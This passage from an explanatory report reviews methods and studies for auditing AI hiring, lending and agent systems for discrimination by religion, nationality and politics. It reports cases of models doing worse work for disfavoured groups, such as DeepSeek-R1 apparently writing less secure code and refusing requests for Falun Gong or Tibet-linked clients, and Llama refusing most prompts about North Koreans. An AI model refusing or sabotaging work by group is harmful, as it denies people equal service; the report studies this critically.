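
Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, found that outcome tests can give misleading results in practice, as well as in theory, when risk distributions differ between groups. They studied 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, where the outcome was whether a search found contraband. Their alternative, the threshold test, uses each group's search rate and search success rate to jointly estimate how risk is distributed within the group and the level of suspicion at which officers search its members. These estimates depend on assumptions about the shape of the risk distributions.

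If a lending model gives numerical scores, an auditor can compare repayment rates among people just above the cut-off. For example, if foreigners in this range repay 90% of the time and citizens 82%, foreigners had to meet a higher standard to get a loan. But repayment data exist only for people who received loans. In hiring, the outcome is often a manager's rating, which may also be biased.

### Splitting a gap into paths

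A causal decomposition estimates how much of a gap between groups arises through qualifications and how much through other routes. *PopResume* introduces 60,884 fictional résumés for applying this method to résumé screening, covering five occupations that include nursing, software development and construction work. The résumés were generated because real collections seldom record applicants' identity, and inserting a new name into a résumé breaks the usual links between gender, education and career.

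To keep those links realistic, they sampled the gender, race, age, state and education of workers aged 18 to 44 from an American census survey. They predicted years of experience from a long-running household survey, then drew first names to match each person's gender and age, and surnames to match their race. Four language models scored the text of the résumés from 0 to 100. Four models that accept images scored pictures of the résumés, with and without a photo of the applicant.

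The total effect of gender is the average score applicants would get as men minus the average they would get as women. The direct effect is the change in score if applicants became men while their education, experience, names and states stayed as they would have been for women. The rest of the total is indirect, and the researchers split it in two:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies.

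Education and experience are the qualifications, and differences that arise through them may be legally defensible. Name and state are the proxies. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored text résumés for accountants, men scored 1.1 points higher overall. The estimated direct effect favoured men by 5.3 points and the effect through qualifications favoured them by another 2.0, while the effect through proxies favoured women by 6.2.

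The researchers tested 120 combinations of occupation, résumé format, model and attribute (gender or race). In six, direct and indirect effects cancelled out, so a comparison of average scores would have shown no gap. The gap arose only through qualifications in another six, and only through proxies in six more. Both indirect paths had significant effects in 53 combinations.

*PopResume* also reports a direct effect in 49 of the 80 combinations without a photo, and concludes that the models inferred gender or race and used it. This result is doubtful. A model can respond only to what is on the résumé, so if the analysis held every detail fixed, including the name, no direct effect of gender could remain. But the researchers sorted first names into broad types, such as male-typical and female-typical, and education into three levels, so a response to an exact name or degree could appear as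 a direct effect. The data also contain few men with women's names, which makes the effects of gender and name hard to separate. Gemini's large and opposite figures, +5.3 and −6.2, may result from this.

The result for photos is easier to believe, because a photo shows gender and race separately from the other details. Adding a photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. Planting a disparity in a known path would test the whole method, but the researchers left that for future work.

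The study tested only gender and race. The census survey it used also records citizenship and birthplace, so a version for nationality looks feasible, but the survey doesn't cover religion or party. Someone would also have to decide whether fluent Arabic or work on an election campaign is a qualification or a proxy for group identity, and that choice could determine whether a gap in outcomes looks defensible.

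### What the law protects and what it requires auditors to measure

Like Title VII, the main American statutes on lending and housing prohibit discrimination by religion and national origin, but not by political party. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that "national origin" in Title VII does not include citizenship, although a separate immigration statute forbids some hiring discrimination based on citizenship.

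| Law | Religion | National origin | Political affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII (employment) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (lending) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fair Housing Act (housing) | Yes | Yes | No |
| District of Columbia Human Rights Act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New York City Local Law 144 (audits of hiring tools) | No | No | No |

Local Law 144 is the best-known law that requires auditors to calculate impact ratios. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers that use automated hiring tools must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and notify candidates. The audit compares sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two. For tools that give scores, it uses the share of each group that scores above the median, much as Anzenberg and colleagues did. The law sets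 no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if the published audit shows large disparities. The audit also doesn't cover religion, so a tool that rejected every Muslim could still have acceptable ratios for race and sex.

Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law, Local Law 144, has been weak. A New York State Comptroller audit published in December 2025 called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city's agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency had particular trouble with employers that did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's notice, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Published audits may therefore give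 too favourable a picture, since employers with bad results have the most reason not to publish.

Gao and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as "high risk". The Act also classes systems that assess creditworthiness or help to decide asylum claims as high risk. Developers of such systems must examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, but the Act does not set a ratio or pass mark. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit.

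### The Workday lawsuit

*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in San Francisco, shows how hard it can be to get the evidence for an outcome audit. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed disparate impact claims to proceed. The remaining claims concern race, sex, age and disability, so the case will not directly settle questions about religion, nationality or politics.

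In June 2026 the judge let one plaintiff argue that hiring tools can treat signs such as medical leave as proxies for disability, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Plaintiffs could perhaps make the same argument about religion if a tool marked down résumés that listed missionary work.

The court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, explains that the plaintiffs may sue Workday as the employers' agent, but only over what its own AI does. If an employer sets its own filter, the court treats Workday like the maker of a spreadsheet. An auditor would therefore need the applicants' records and a list of the features each employer had switched on. The court has refused to make Workday hand over those records,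 which belong to its customers. It also ruled that lawyer-client privilege covers Workday's bias tests of one tool.

On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed a request for a class action and asked the judge to break up a group of more than 15,000 people suing it for age discrimination. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data obtained for the case do not include it. It also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or no reply, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

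Comparing employers that have a feature on with those that have it off is a sensible way to isolate its effect. But people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly report rejections, whichever employers they applied to. A useful comparison would need the records of all applicants, including those who got jobs. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to stop using disparate-impact theory. So similar cases will probably have to come from private plaintiffs.

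### Missing identity data

An outcome audit requires data on the group identity of real applicants, whereas in a substitution test the auditor assigns the identity. Such data seldom exist for religion and party. Many American employers ask applicants for their race and sex, but few ask about their religion or politics. Outside mortgages, American lenders generally may not ask about race, religion or national origin. European data-protection law prohibits most processing of data on religion and political opinions, but does not put nationality in the same category. The AI Act makes a narrow exception for developers of high-risk systems who strictly need such data to detect and correct bias.

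In Northern Ireland, employers with more than ten full-time staff must monitor whether their workers come from the Protestant or Catholic community. If a worker does not say, the employer may infer it from details such as the school they attended.

Auditors elsewhere often infer a person's group from their name. American census tables list the racial make-up of people with each common surname, and *PopResume* counted a surname as Asian, Black or White only if more than half of the people with that surname belonged to that group. This rule misses many Black Americans because their surnames are often more common among White people. No equivalent official table exists for religion.

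These errors usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 60% of non-Muslims and 40% of Muslims, an impact ratio of 0.67. An auditor sorts applicants by name. Of those labelled Muslim, 60% really are, and of those labelled non-Muslim, 10% are Muslim. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the lender's decisions, then

measured gap = true gap × (0.60 − 0.10).

The 20-point gap shrinks to 10 points, with measured approval rates of 48% and 58%. Their ratio is 0.83, so a lender that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it.

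The auditor's errors in labelling people's groups may also be correlated with the model's decisions. A model that reacts to Muslim-sounding names will penalise applicants called Fatima but not a convert called Emily. If the auditor also infers religion from names, the people they label Muslim will be the ones the model treats worst, and the measured gap can be larger than the true average gap for all Muslims.

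In many American states, an auditor could identify applicants' party by matching them to public voter rolls. This leaves out foreigners and anyone who has not registered, and common names produce false matches. A voluntary survey avoids guesswork, but people who fear discrimination are probably the least likely to answer. Some of them would be reassured if an independent body collected the answers and gave the employer only group totals. Totals work poorly for small groups, however. With 12 Muslim applicants, one more acceptance changes the selection rate by about eight percentage points, and even a group total may reveal who was rejected.

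## Testing agents that take actions

An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a search engine, an email account or a customer database. A lender's agent might approve a Christian and a Muslim applicant on identical terms, but ask the Muslim applicant for three more documents and take a week longer to decide. Comparing selection rates would miss this difference because they measure only the final decisions. An auditor has to compare what the agent did before each decision.

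### Where treatment can differ

An agent can treat people differently through at least five channels before anyone makes a final decision.

| Channel | What the auditor logs | Example of unequal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Records opened | Every search, file and database query | The agent looks for criminal charges only when the applicant is foreign |
| Extra proof | Every request for a document or explanation | It asks a Muslim charity to name its donors, but not a Christian one |
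| Quality of work | The finished product, scored without the identity | It leaves a security hole in one party's campaign website |
| Refusal and delay | Refusals, abandoned tasks, retries and time taken | It retries a failed payment to one group and gives up on another |
| Handover | Notes, summaries and data passed on | It reports a small inconsistency in one asylum seeker's account and omits the same one from another's |

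Some differences are legitimate. For example, a lender may have to check a foreign applicant's residence permit. Before the test starts, the auditor should list the steps that the rules require for each group, then count only differences that go beyond them. A difference in one channel can be hard to interpret on its own. An agent that opens more files on foreigners may be looking for reasons to reject them, or making an extra effort to help applicants with short credit histories.

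### Running the comparison

The auditor builds a simulated workplace with copies of the lender's files, an email account, saved web pages and a clock that the auditor controls. The auditor then adds two versions of one application that differ only in the applicant's group identity, such as citizenship. Within each version, every record that the agent might open has to show the same identity. If a passport scan still showed the original nationality, the agent would have a good reason to ask for more proof.

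Everything outside the agent should respond the same way in both versions. The simulated applicant needs scripted replies, because a second language model playing that part might write differently as a foreigner. Live web searches would also return different results from day to day.

Each run starts from a fresh copy of the workplace, so that no notes or files remain from earlier runs. Software records every message and every tool call, with its inputs and results. The auditor runs each version many times and compares the two versions on each channel, for example by the share of runs in which the agent requests extra documents. Each channel needs its own noise floor. If an agent opens anywhere from 6 to 11 files on the same application, the auditor will need many runs to detect an average difference of half a file. Testing five channels also requires a correction for multiple comparisons.

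People or models who grade the finished work should not see the client's group identity. Hiding it can take some effort in code, because the client's name often appears in comments and page titles.

No one appears to have published a test like this that uses working tools and job, loan or asylum cases differing only in the affected person's religion, nationality or party. Existing studies each cover one or two of the channels, and most examine only a single answer from the model.

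### Why runs diverge, and how replay helps

Suppose a lender's agent searches the web for 40% of Muslim applicants and 20% of Christian ones, even though their files are otherwise identical. The search turns up an old court judgment against someone with the same name. The agent rejects 30% of applicants when it sees the judgment and 10% when it doesn't, whatever their religion.

Muslims rejected = 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18%

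Christians rejected = 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%

The four-point gap comes entirely from the choice to search. That choice changes the information the agent has, so everything that follows differs too. The runs for Muslim applicants will contain more questions about debts, longer delays and more notes to the loan officer expressing concern. An auditor who counted each of these as a separate bias would find four or five where the agent has one. Similarly, a random difference at the first step can make two runs of the same application differ from then on.

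Comparing only the runs in which the agent searched can mislead, because with Christian applicants the agent may search only when the file looks weak. The Christians in the comparison would then be weaker applicants on average than the Muslims, which could hide a bias in the final decision.

Replay avoids this problem. The auditor saves the complete state of a run at a chosen moment, including the conversation so far, the files and the clock. Then the auditor makes two copies that differ only in the identity, and lets the agent continue many times from each. Morla and colleagues define the disparity at one component of an agent in this way. If *a*(*g*) is the action the component takes for group *g*, and *a*(*g*₀) its action for the reference group with all its other inputs the same, then

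disparity at the component = average of δ(*a*(*g*), *a*(*g*₀)),

where δ is either a difference in scores or a count of changed decisions.

In the loan example, replay from the start would show the agent running web searches on 40% of applicants in one group and 20% in the other. Replay from just after the search would show it rejecting 30% of each group. The lender would then know to change the rule on web searches and could leave the decision step alone.

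To replay a saved run with a different identity, the auditor has to change the identity everywhere in the saved history, including the agent's own earlier messages. The edited history may be one the agent would seldom produce. For example, if the agent almost never runs a search in cases involving Christians, it would rarely reach the Christian version of a state saved after a search. The result can also depend on which runs supply the saved states, so the auditor should take them from both groups. Some commercial models return only a summary of their reasoning, so an outside auditor cannot restore the exact state.

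### Requests for extra proof

*AgentFairBench*, the benchmark by Morla and colleagues, comes closest to measuring whether a model demands more evidence from some people. The model receives a hiring, lending or triage profile under one of six kinds of name, with one of five instructions:

- decide directly;
- decide directly, with added procedural text to make the prompt longer;
- reason step by step, then decide;
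- imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptical reviewer, then decide;
- request one more piece of information if needed, then decide.

The longer prompt is a control that matches the length of the instruction to reason. If reasoning changes the result and the extra text does not, the change is not due to length.

Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions from Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Fable and from Llama 3.1 8B. In all four hiring results that remained significant after correction, White men's names had the lowest scores. With the direct instruction, Sonnet advanced 50.0% of profiles with White men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, an impact ratio of 0.774. None of the other 33 combinations of model, task and instruction had a ratio below four fifths. The researchers had predicted that more elaborate instructions would widen the gaps. They found no steady increase,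 but the study was too small to rule one out.

Haiku asked for more information in 16.7% of hiring runs with Black women's names and in 8.3% to 13.3% of runs with the other names, but the difference between groups was not significant (p = 0.78). With 60 runs per group, the interval for Black women is 9% to 28%, so this test could easily have missed a gap of ten points. An earlier version of the analysis had reported a near-significant p-value of 0.063. Morla and colleagues traced it to a bug that kept only the last of several repeated calls and discarded two thirds of the main model's data. Errors like this are easy to make with agent logs, which are more complicated than lists of decisions.

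The main limit of *AgentFairBench* is that each condition was a single call to the model, and no tools ran. Under the last instruction, the model could say that it wanted more information, but it received none and decided anyway. The benchmark therefore does not show which records an agent would open, what it would do with them, or how an early difference would affect later steps. Another limit is that its names signal only race and gender.

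*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) hints that nationality and religion may affect the rules language models write for a robot to follow. None of the models used a stereotyped word, but adding a location to a scenario changed the actions the robot could take and the outcomes it could reach. When the label was "China (mixed religion)", Qwen 3.8 added a check for sufficient evidence that no other model used. This is a single observation, and the study doesn't treat it as confirmed bias. Some such changes could be correct, since workplace procedures differ between countries.

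### DeepSeek-R1 and code for disfavoured groups

The best-known test of work quality is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025), by the security company CrowdStrike. Researchers asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to complete 50 coding tasks in areas such as databases, web development and cryptography. The plain instruction told the model that it was an assistant that generates code. Other versions added who the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The researchers sent each task five times with each of the 121 versions of the instruction, which gave 30,250 answers. A language model scored every answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

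When CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 a plain coding instruction, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share with severe flaws rose to 27.2%. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always wrote it. CrowdStrike ran the published model directly, so a filter on DeepSeek's website or app can't explain the refusals.

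The rise in flawed code is weaker evidence than it looks. CrowdStrike reports that several of the triggers had statistically significant effects, but it doesn't publish the tests. The following rough check is therefore not CrowdStrike's own. Fifty tasks with five runs each give 250 answers per version. The average of the two rates is 23.1%, so

*z* = (0.272 − 0.190) / √(2 × 0.231 × 0.769 / 250) ≈ 2.2.

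For one comparison planned in advance, that would be significant, with a p-value of about 0.03. But CrowdStrike could compare 120 versions with the plain one, and a Bonferroni correction for 120 tests requires a *z* of about 3.5. If no trigger had any effect, about two of the 120 would still show a rise this large by chance. The Tibet figure alone can't carry the conclusion. (Because every version used the same tasks, a comparison task by task might give a higher or lower *z*, but that would need results that CrowdStrike has not published.)

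The Tibet version also added two things at once, an industrial control system and a place. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, which covered an earlier release of the findings in September 2025, gives a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems with no group named. Compared with that rate, adding Tibet raised the rate by 4.4 points, and *z* falls to about 1.1. The rate for the Islamic State was 42.1%, too high to be explained by chance. But most governments regard the Islamic State as a terrorist organisation, so a model could do worse work for it for reasons unrelated to Chinese politics.

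A better analysis would pool all the versions that mention Tibet and compare them with the same settings without Tibet. With a dozen settings, each side would have 3,000 answers, easily enough to detect a four-point rise. CrowdStrike may have done something like this, since it reports that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim people in western China) or Tibet led to significantly less secure code. Nobody else can check this without the rates for each version. In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) suspects that CrowdStrike chose to report a particularly bad case and that the figures for Taiwan, Hong Kong and the other Tibet versions were lower.

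The scoring is another reason for doubt. A human annotator scored 85 of the answers, and the model-based judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. If the judge's errors were equally common for every group, they would mostly make a real gap look smaller. But generated code can name the organisation it is for, and the judge might be stricter with code for Falun Gong than with code for a bank. The 85 answers are too few to show whether this happened, because there is less than one for each version of the instruction.

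CrowdStrike also sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in alarming findings about AI-written code. This doesn't justify dismissing the study, but it makes publishing the tasks and full results more important. *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, adds no independent evidence because it summarises news reports about CrowdStrike's work.

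The refusals are much harder to explain as chance. Refusing 45% of requests is a large effect when other models almost never refuse, and detecting a refusal takes less judgement than grading security. Refusals also make code quality harder to compare, because the tasks the model completes may be easier than the ones it refuses. An auditor can account for both refusals and insecure code by measuring the share of each group's requests that produce secure code. If a model refused 45% of one group's requests and a quarter of its remaining answers were insecure, 41% of that group's requests would produce secure code. With no refusals and DeepSeek-R1's baseline rate of insecure code, the figure would be 81%.

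There seems to have been only one replication attempt, and it failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, describes four approaches tried in a research training programme, including scoring from 1 to 5 as CrowdStrike did, yes-or-no questions about specific flaws, and automatic code analysis on 282 tasks. None showed a noticeable difference between two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control. The model also solved ordinary programming problems normally, and refused only when the prompt described the client as affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

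This failure doesn't refute CrowdStrike's finding. The first approach used 20 tasks with five runs each. With 100 answers per trigger, a real rise from 19% to 27.2% would be statistically significant less than a third of the time. In addition, 85% of the answers in that approach were vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase and suggests that the tasks or the grading were very different from CrowdStrike's. gersonkroiz acknowledges lacking security expertise and notes that the original left out details. The near absence of refusals is more puzzling, because differences in grading would not explain it. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on DeepSeek's later models.

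CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the party line may have given it negative associations with certain groups, which then affected its coding. Other tests would be needed to determine whether a result like this indicates loyalty to the Chinese state.

### Work quality in other tasks

A developer's nationality can affect the code a model writes even when that nationality isn't politically charged. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,055 programming puzzles with a description of the developer they were helping. The description included the developer's nationality (Brazilian, Indian or Spanish), gender, and years of experience (one or seven). Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of correct solutions was on average 1.54 percentage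 points lower with a description than without one, while GPT-OSS-120B did better with every description. The researchers found no systematic pattern in security flaws.

Comparing each description with no description mixes the effects of nationality, gender and experience. Comparing an Indian developer with a Brazilian one of the same gender and experience would isolate nationality better. GPT-OSS-120B also failed to produce a usable answer to 275 of the plain prompts, compared with 177 to 228 for each description, so its improvement may partly reflect which puzzles remained. Finding no security pattern does not contradict CrowdStrike's findings, because competition puzzles rarely involve passwords or databases and leave little room for security flaws.

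Puzzles with known answers and medical exam questions share an advantage, which is that software can grade them without being influenced by the group identity. *Calibrated?* (2026) added one sentence to each of 2,364 questions, stating that the patient was Catholic, Muslim or atheist, and reports that markers of religion and sexual orientation distort models' accuracy and confidence. Answering an exam question is very different from treating a patient as an agent, but a model that misdiagnoses one group more often is clearly doing worse work for that group.

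Studies that give an identity to the agent itself don't measure how it treats the people affected by its decisions. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026), DeepSeek V3's performance in a card game dropped by 26.2% when it took the role of someone from Africa. This does not show that it would do worse work for an African client.

### Refusals and effort

Many audits discard refusals before scoring a model's answers, which can hide large differences between groups. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models what should be done in situations such as housing assistance or caregiving, involving an American or a North Korean with a current or past mental health condition. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. Gemma 3 and Mistral refused none.

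The researchers then gave the refusals to seven automatic bias detectors, and none identified the disparity. Most of the detectors that could distinguish between answers treated a polite refusal as unbiased, so including refusals made the models look less biased against North Koreans. One word list showed a larger gap, but only because it counted "can" as an offensive term and matched it in "I can't". A detector that evaluates one answer at a time cannot detect that another group receives fewer refusals.

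Automated searches can miscount refusals. The original search pattern missed 20 of Llama's refusals because they used a curly apostrophe in "can't" and the pattern recognised only a straight one. Without a correction, the ratio between the two groups' refusal rates would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates by group alongside the bias in completed answers, with a separate category for answers that begin with a disclaimer. Their finding comes from one small model and 30 situations per nationality, so it is better evidence of what an audit can miss than of how common the problem is.

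*Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that chat models declined the same political question more often when the user's profile suggested they were conservative. In the Llama models, refusal rates varied by 8 to 17 percentage points with the user's ideology or race, but by only 2 to 6 with gender, age or education. In Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini and GPT-6 Luna, the topic affected refusals more than the user's profile did. A user's views are at least related to a political question, so an agent doing an unrelated task, such as booking a flight, might not treat conservatives differently.

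An agent can also accept a task but put little effort into it. In an exploratory experiment from *Value Leakage*, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

An auditor could measure an agent's effort by giving it a payment tool that always fails and counting how many times it tries. The payment should raise no legal or political question of its own. A refund owed to a member of each party would work better than a donation to each party, because an agent might decline to make political donations regardless of which party it favoured.

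A records office that never answers or a form that rejects the first upload could do the same in a test of loan or visa agents.

### What an agent passes on

When several agents share a task, bias can enter through one agent and take effect in another. Morla and colleagues cite Madigan and colleagues' simulation of credit scoring, in which the group of agents showed a bias that could not be attributed to any single agent.

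*Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026) compared one model with a chain of nine agents in a simulated disaster. Patients arrived over time and competed for a few hospital beds. The patients in each pair had the same injuries and story but differed in nationality, religion, body type or a detail such as phone brand. In one condition, a single call to GPT-4o-mini assessed the patient, allocated the bed and checked its own decision. In the other, four agents assessed patients, three allocated beds and two checked the decisions.

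The two members of a pair received different outcomes in 79 of 1,152 pairs (6.9%) with the single model and 70 of 1,152 (6.1%) with the chain. The difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance. But splitting up the work made disparities easier to catch, because the single model almost never objected to its own decisions, while the separate auditors often raised objections.

The auditors' success depended on how many cases they could review. They missed 18.4% of the unequal outcomes in the chain (7 of 38 pairs) with unlimited reviews and 43.8% (14 of 32) with one review per round. In 11 of those 14 pairs, the auditor never reviewed the case. When the auditors did review a case, they caught the problem about as often with limited reviews as with unlimited ones. In a follow-up, they looked first at refusals of care and at decisions whose explanation mentioned a protected attribute,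 which raised the share of unequal outcomes they reviewed from 65.6% to 91.7%.

Arslan treats every unequal outcome as bias, which is too strong. The study includes no pairs with identical identities, so it cannot measure how often outcomes differ by chance, and random variation could account for some or all of the 6% to 7%. The results also pool nationality and religion with body type and phone brand, and do not report which groups did worse. The simulation is therefore better evidence about the value of independent auditors than about bias against any religion or nationality. GPT-4o-mini is also an old model.

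The simulation's rule that an agent should not pass on personal details the next agent doesn't need is worth copying. An auditor can use this rule to locate a bias by replaying the handover with the patient's religion removed. If the gap between groups disappears, the later agents were reacting to the stated religion. If it remains, the assessor's score or wording already differed between the groups.

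The wording of a model's output matters most when a person will read it next. In one task in *MIRAGE*, a benchmark by Mohammad and Sheikh, a model summarises a refugee's claim for an official. The benchmark also adds news articles to some prompts to test whether recent coverage of conflicts increases anti-Muslim bias. Its published figures are only placeholders.

The refugee task is a good idea because two summaries can contain only true statements and still lead an official to different decisions, for example if one opens with the evidence of persecution and the other with a gap in the dates. An auditor could give officials summaries of both versions of the file, with the religion removed, and ask how credible each claim seems. The auditor could also list the facts in the file beforehand and count how often each one appears in the summaries.

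## Personas and forced choices between groups

Substitution tests change the identity of the affected person. Researchers have also assigned a group identity to the model or its user, and have made models choose which of two groups' lives to save. Some of these tests cover politics, nationality or religion, which hiring audits rarely cover, but their results are easy to mistake for evidence of discrimination.

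### Two kinds of persona test

In a *persona test*, the model either plays a member of a group or is told that its user is one. Suppose a bank accepts loan applications on paper and online. In a role-play test, the model plays a conservative customer and chooses the paper or online form. In a user-identity test, the model acts as the bank's assistant, is told that the customer is a conservative, and chooses which form to send.

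A model that picks a paper form when role-playing a conservative has learned to associate conservatives with a preference for paper, but that association hasn't affected anyone yet. The model treats a customer differently because of their politics when it sends a paper form to a conservative who never mentioned paper. Neither result shows whether the model would approve the customer's loan.

### An atlas of everyday decisions

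Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, used role-play to look for stereotypes in ordinary activities. They took 268 activities from the American Time Use Survey, such as caring for a sick child, and paired each with race, gender identity and political ideology in turn, making 804 pairings. GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario with two reasonable actions for each pairing. It then played 20 personas from each group, each with an invented name, background and personality, and chose one of the two actions as each persona. Each political scenario had five groups, from very conservative to very liberal, and therefore 100 personas.

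The atlas, published in November 2026, contains 506 scenarios in which the groups chose differently. In one, only 25% of very conservative personas completed the census online, while every persona in the other four groups did. In another, none of the very conservative personas used their building's shared digital reminders, but all the liberal and very liberal ones did. The atlas doesn't cover religion or nationality.

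The search was designed to find gaps between groups, and Alexander and colleagues say plainly that its result, 506 of 804 pairings, does not estimate how common such gaps are in everyday situations. They kept a scenario only if the gap was statistically significant. Otherwise, GPT-5.4 could write a new scenario for the same pairing up to three more times, each time given the size and p-value of the previous gap. Even if a model ignored identity, a pairing with four chances to pass at the 5% level would pass about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴), which would produce roughly 150 false discoveries across 804 pairings. Most of the 506 are therefore probably real.

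The size of the gaps can also mislead, because the researchers measured each gap as the highest group's share minus the lowest group's. With five groups of 20 personas and a true rate of 50% in all of them, random variation would produce an average gap of about 26 percentage points. Their significance test accounts for this, but a reader who sees a 30-point gap might overlook it.

Alexander and colleagues reran 306 of the scenarios on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max. The groups' choices came out in the same order as with GPT-5.4 in 92.8% and 94.1% of cases, respectively, which suggests that the stereotypes are not unique to GPT-5.4. But all three models played the same personas. If the invented biographies made very conservative people more wary of technology, the models could have been following the biographies, and their agreement would be weak evidence of how each model responds to the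 political label.

The researchers also asked 500 Americans to choose which scenarios most deserved a review. Some took the results as facts about real groups and accepted those that matched their own stereotypes. One wrote that "us Conservatives are patient" and assumed that liberals who ordered through an app were too lazy to do otherwise. Auditors should therefore be wary of dropping a finding because reviewers consider it realistic.

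### What role-play can reveal

A role-play result is mainly evidence of what a model has learned to expect of a group's members. A model could expect conservatives to avoid online forms and still assess their loan applications fairly. It could also play a Muslim applicant convincingly and still reject real Muslim applicants more often than others. To test how a model treats a group, an auditor has to have it make decisions about people in that group.

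The expectations may also be wrong. In 48.6% of the atlas's scenarios, all 20 personas in at least one group made the same choice, even though they had different personalities. The politically moderate personas were unanimous most often, but real moderates surely disagree more than these personas did.

Role-play by nationality seems particularly inaccurate. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had five models answer 180 opinion questions as people from 15 countries, and compared the answers with those of real respondents. They divided the average distance between the models' answers and the human ones by the average distance between the answers of different countries. A ratio of 1 would mean that the models were as far from the humans as the countries were from one another. The ratio was 6.14 with a prompt from earlier research and 1.94 with one that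 the researchers had optimised using real answers. So even with the better prompt, a country's real answers were, on average, closer to those of another country than to those of a model playing its people.

Inaccurate expectations can still do harm when people act on them. Alexander and colleagues give the example of a city that simulates its residents, finds that the simulated conservatives all want paper forms, and reduces its digital outreach to conservatives. Similarly, a personal assistant that predicts its user will dislike online forms might telephone a clinic instead of booking through the website, leaving the user with no written record if something went wrong. An auditor can test for such differences in treatment by keeping the assistant in its normal role and changing only the user's identity.

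### Changing the user's identity

When the user is also the affected person, a user-identity test is a kind of substitution test. The study of medical, legal and salary advice by Tonneau and colleagues is probably the best recent example. Different cues for the user's race often gave opposite results, so a test that only states "I am a Muslim" might reveal little about how the model treats users whose religion it infers from a name or from earlier conversations. It also matters whether the user has brought up their identity. A Muslim who asks about mortgages may welcome information about interest-free ones, but leaving out the ordinary ones takes away their choice.

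When the user is judging somebody else, the model may favour applicants who resemble the user. An auditor can detect this by varying both the user's and the applicant's identities. In this invented example, loan officers from two religions submit the same files, and the table shows the model's approval rates.

| | Christian applicant | Muslim applicant | Gap in favour of Christians |
|---|---|---|---|
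| Christian loan officer | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| Muslim loan officer | 56% | 58% | −2 points |

The gap in favour of Christians averages two points across both officers, but it differs by 6 − (−2) = 8 points between them, so the model mostly favours applicants of the officer's own religion. A test that left out the officer's identity could miss this. The eight-point figure is the difference between two gaps, so detecting a change of a given size takes roughly twice as many files as detecting a single gap of that size.

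### From forced choices to exchange rates

A more direct approach is to make the model choose between groups. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) presented models with two outcomes and asked which state of the world they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. One outcome might be that 600 people from one country are saved from a terminal illness, and the other that 500 people from another country are.

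The researchers put each pair to the model several times in both orders, then fitted a *utility* to each outcome, which is a number that represents how strongly the model favours it. A model's answers vary, so they treated the utility of an outcome *x* as a normal distribution with mean μₓ and variance σₓ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

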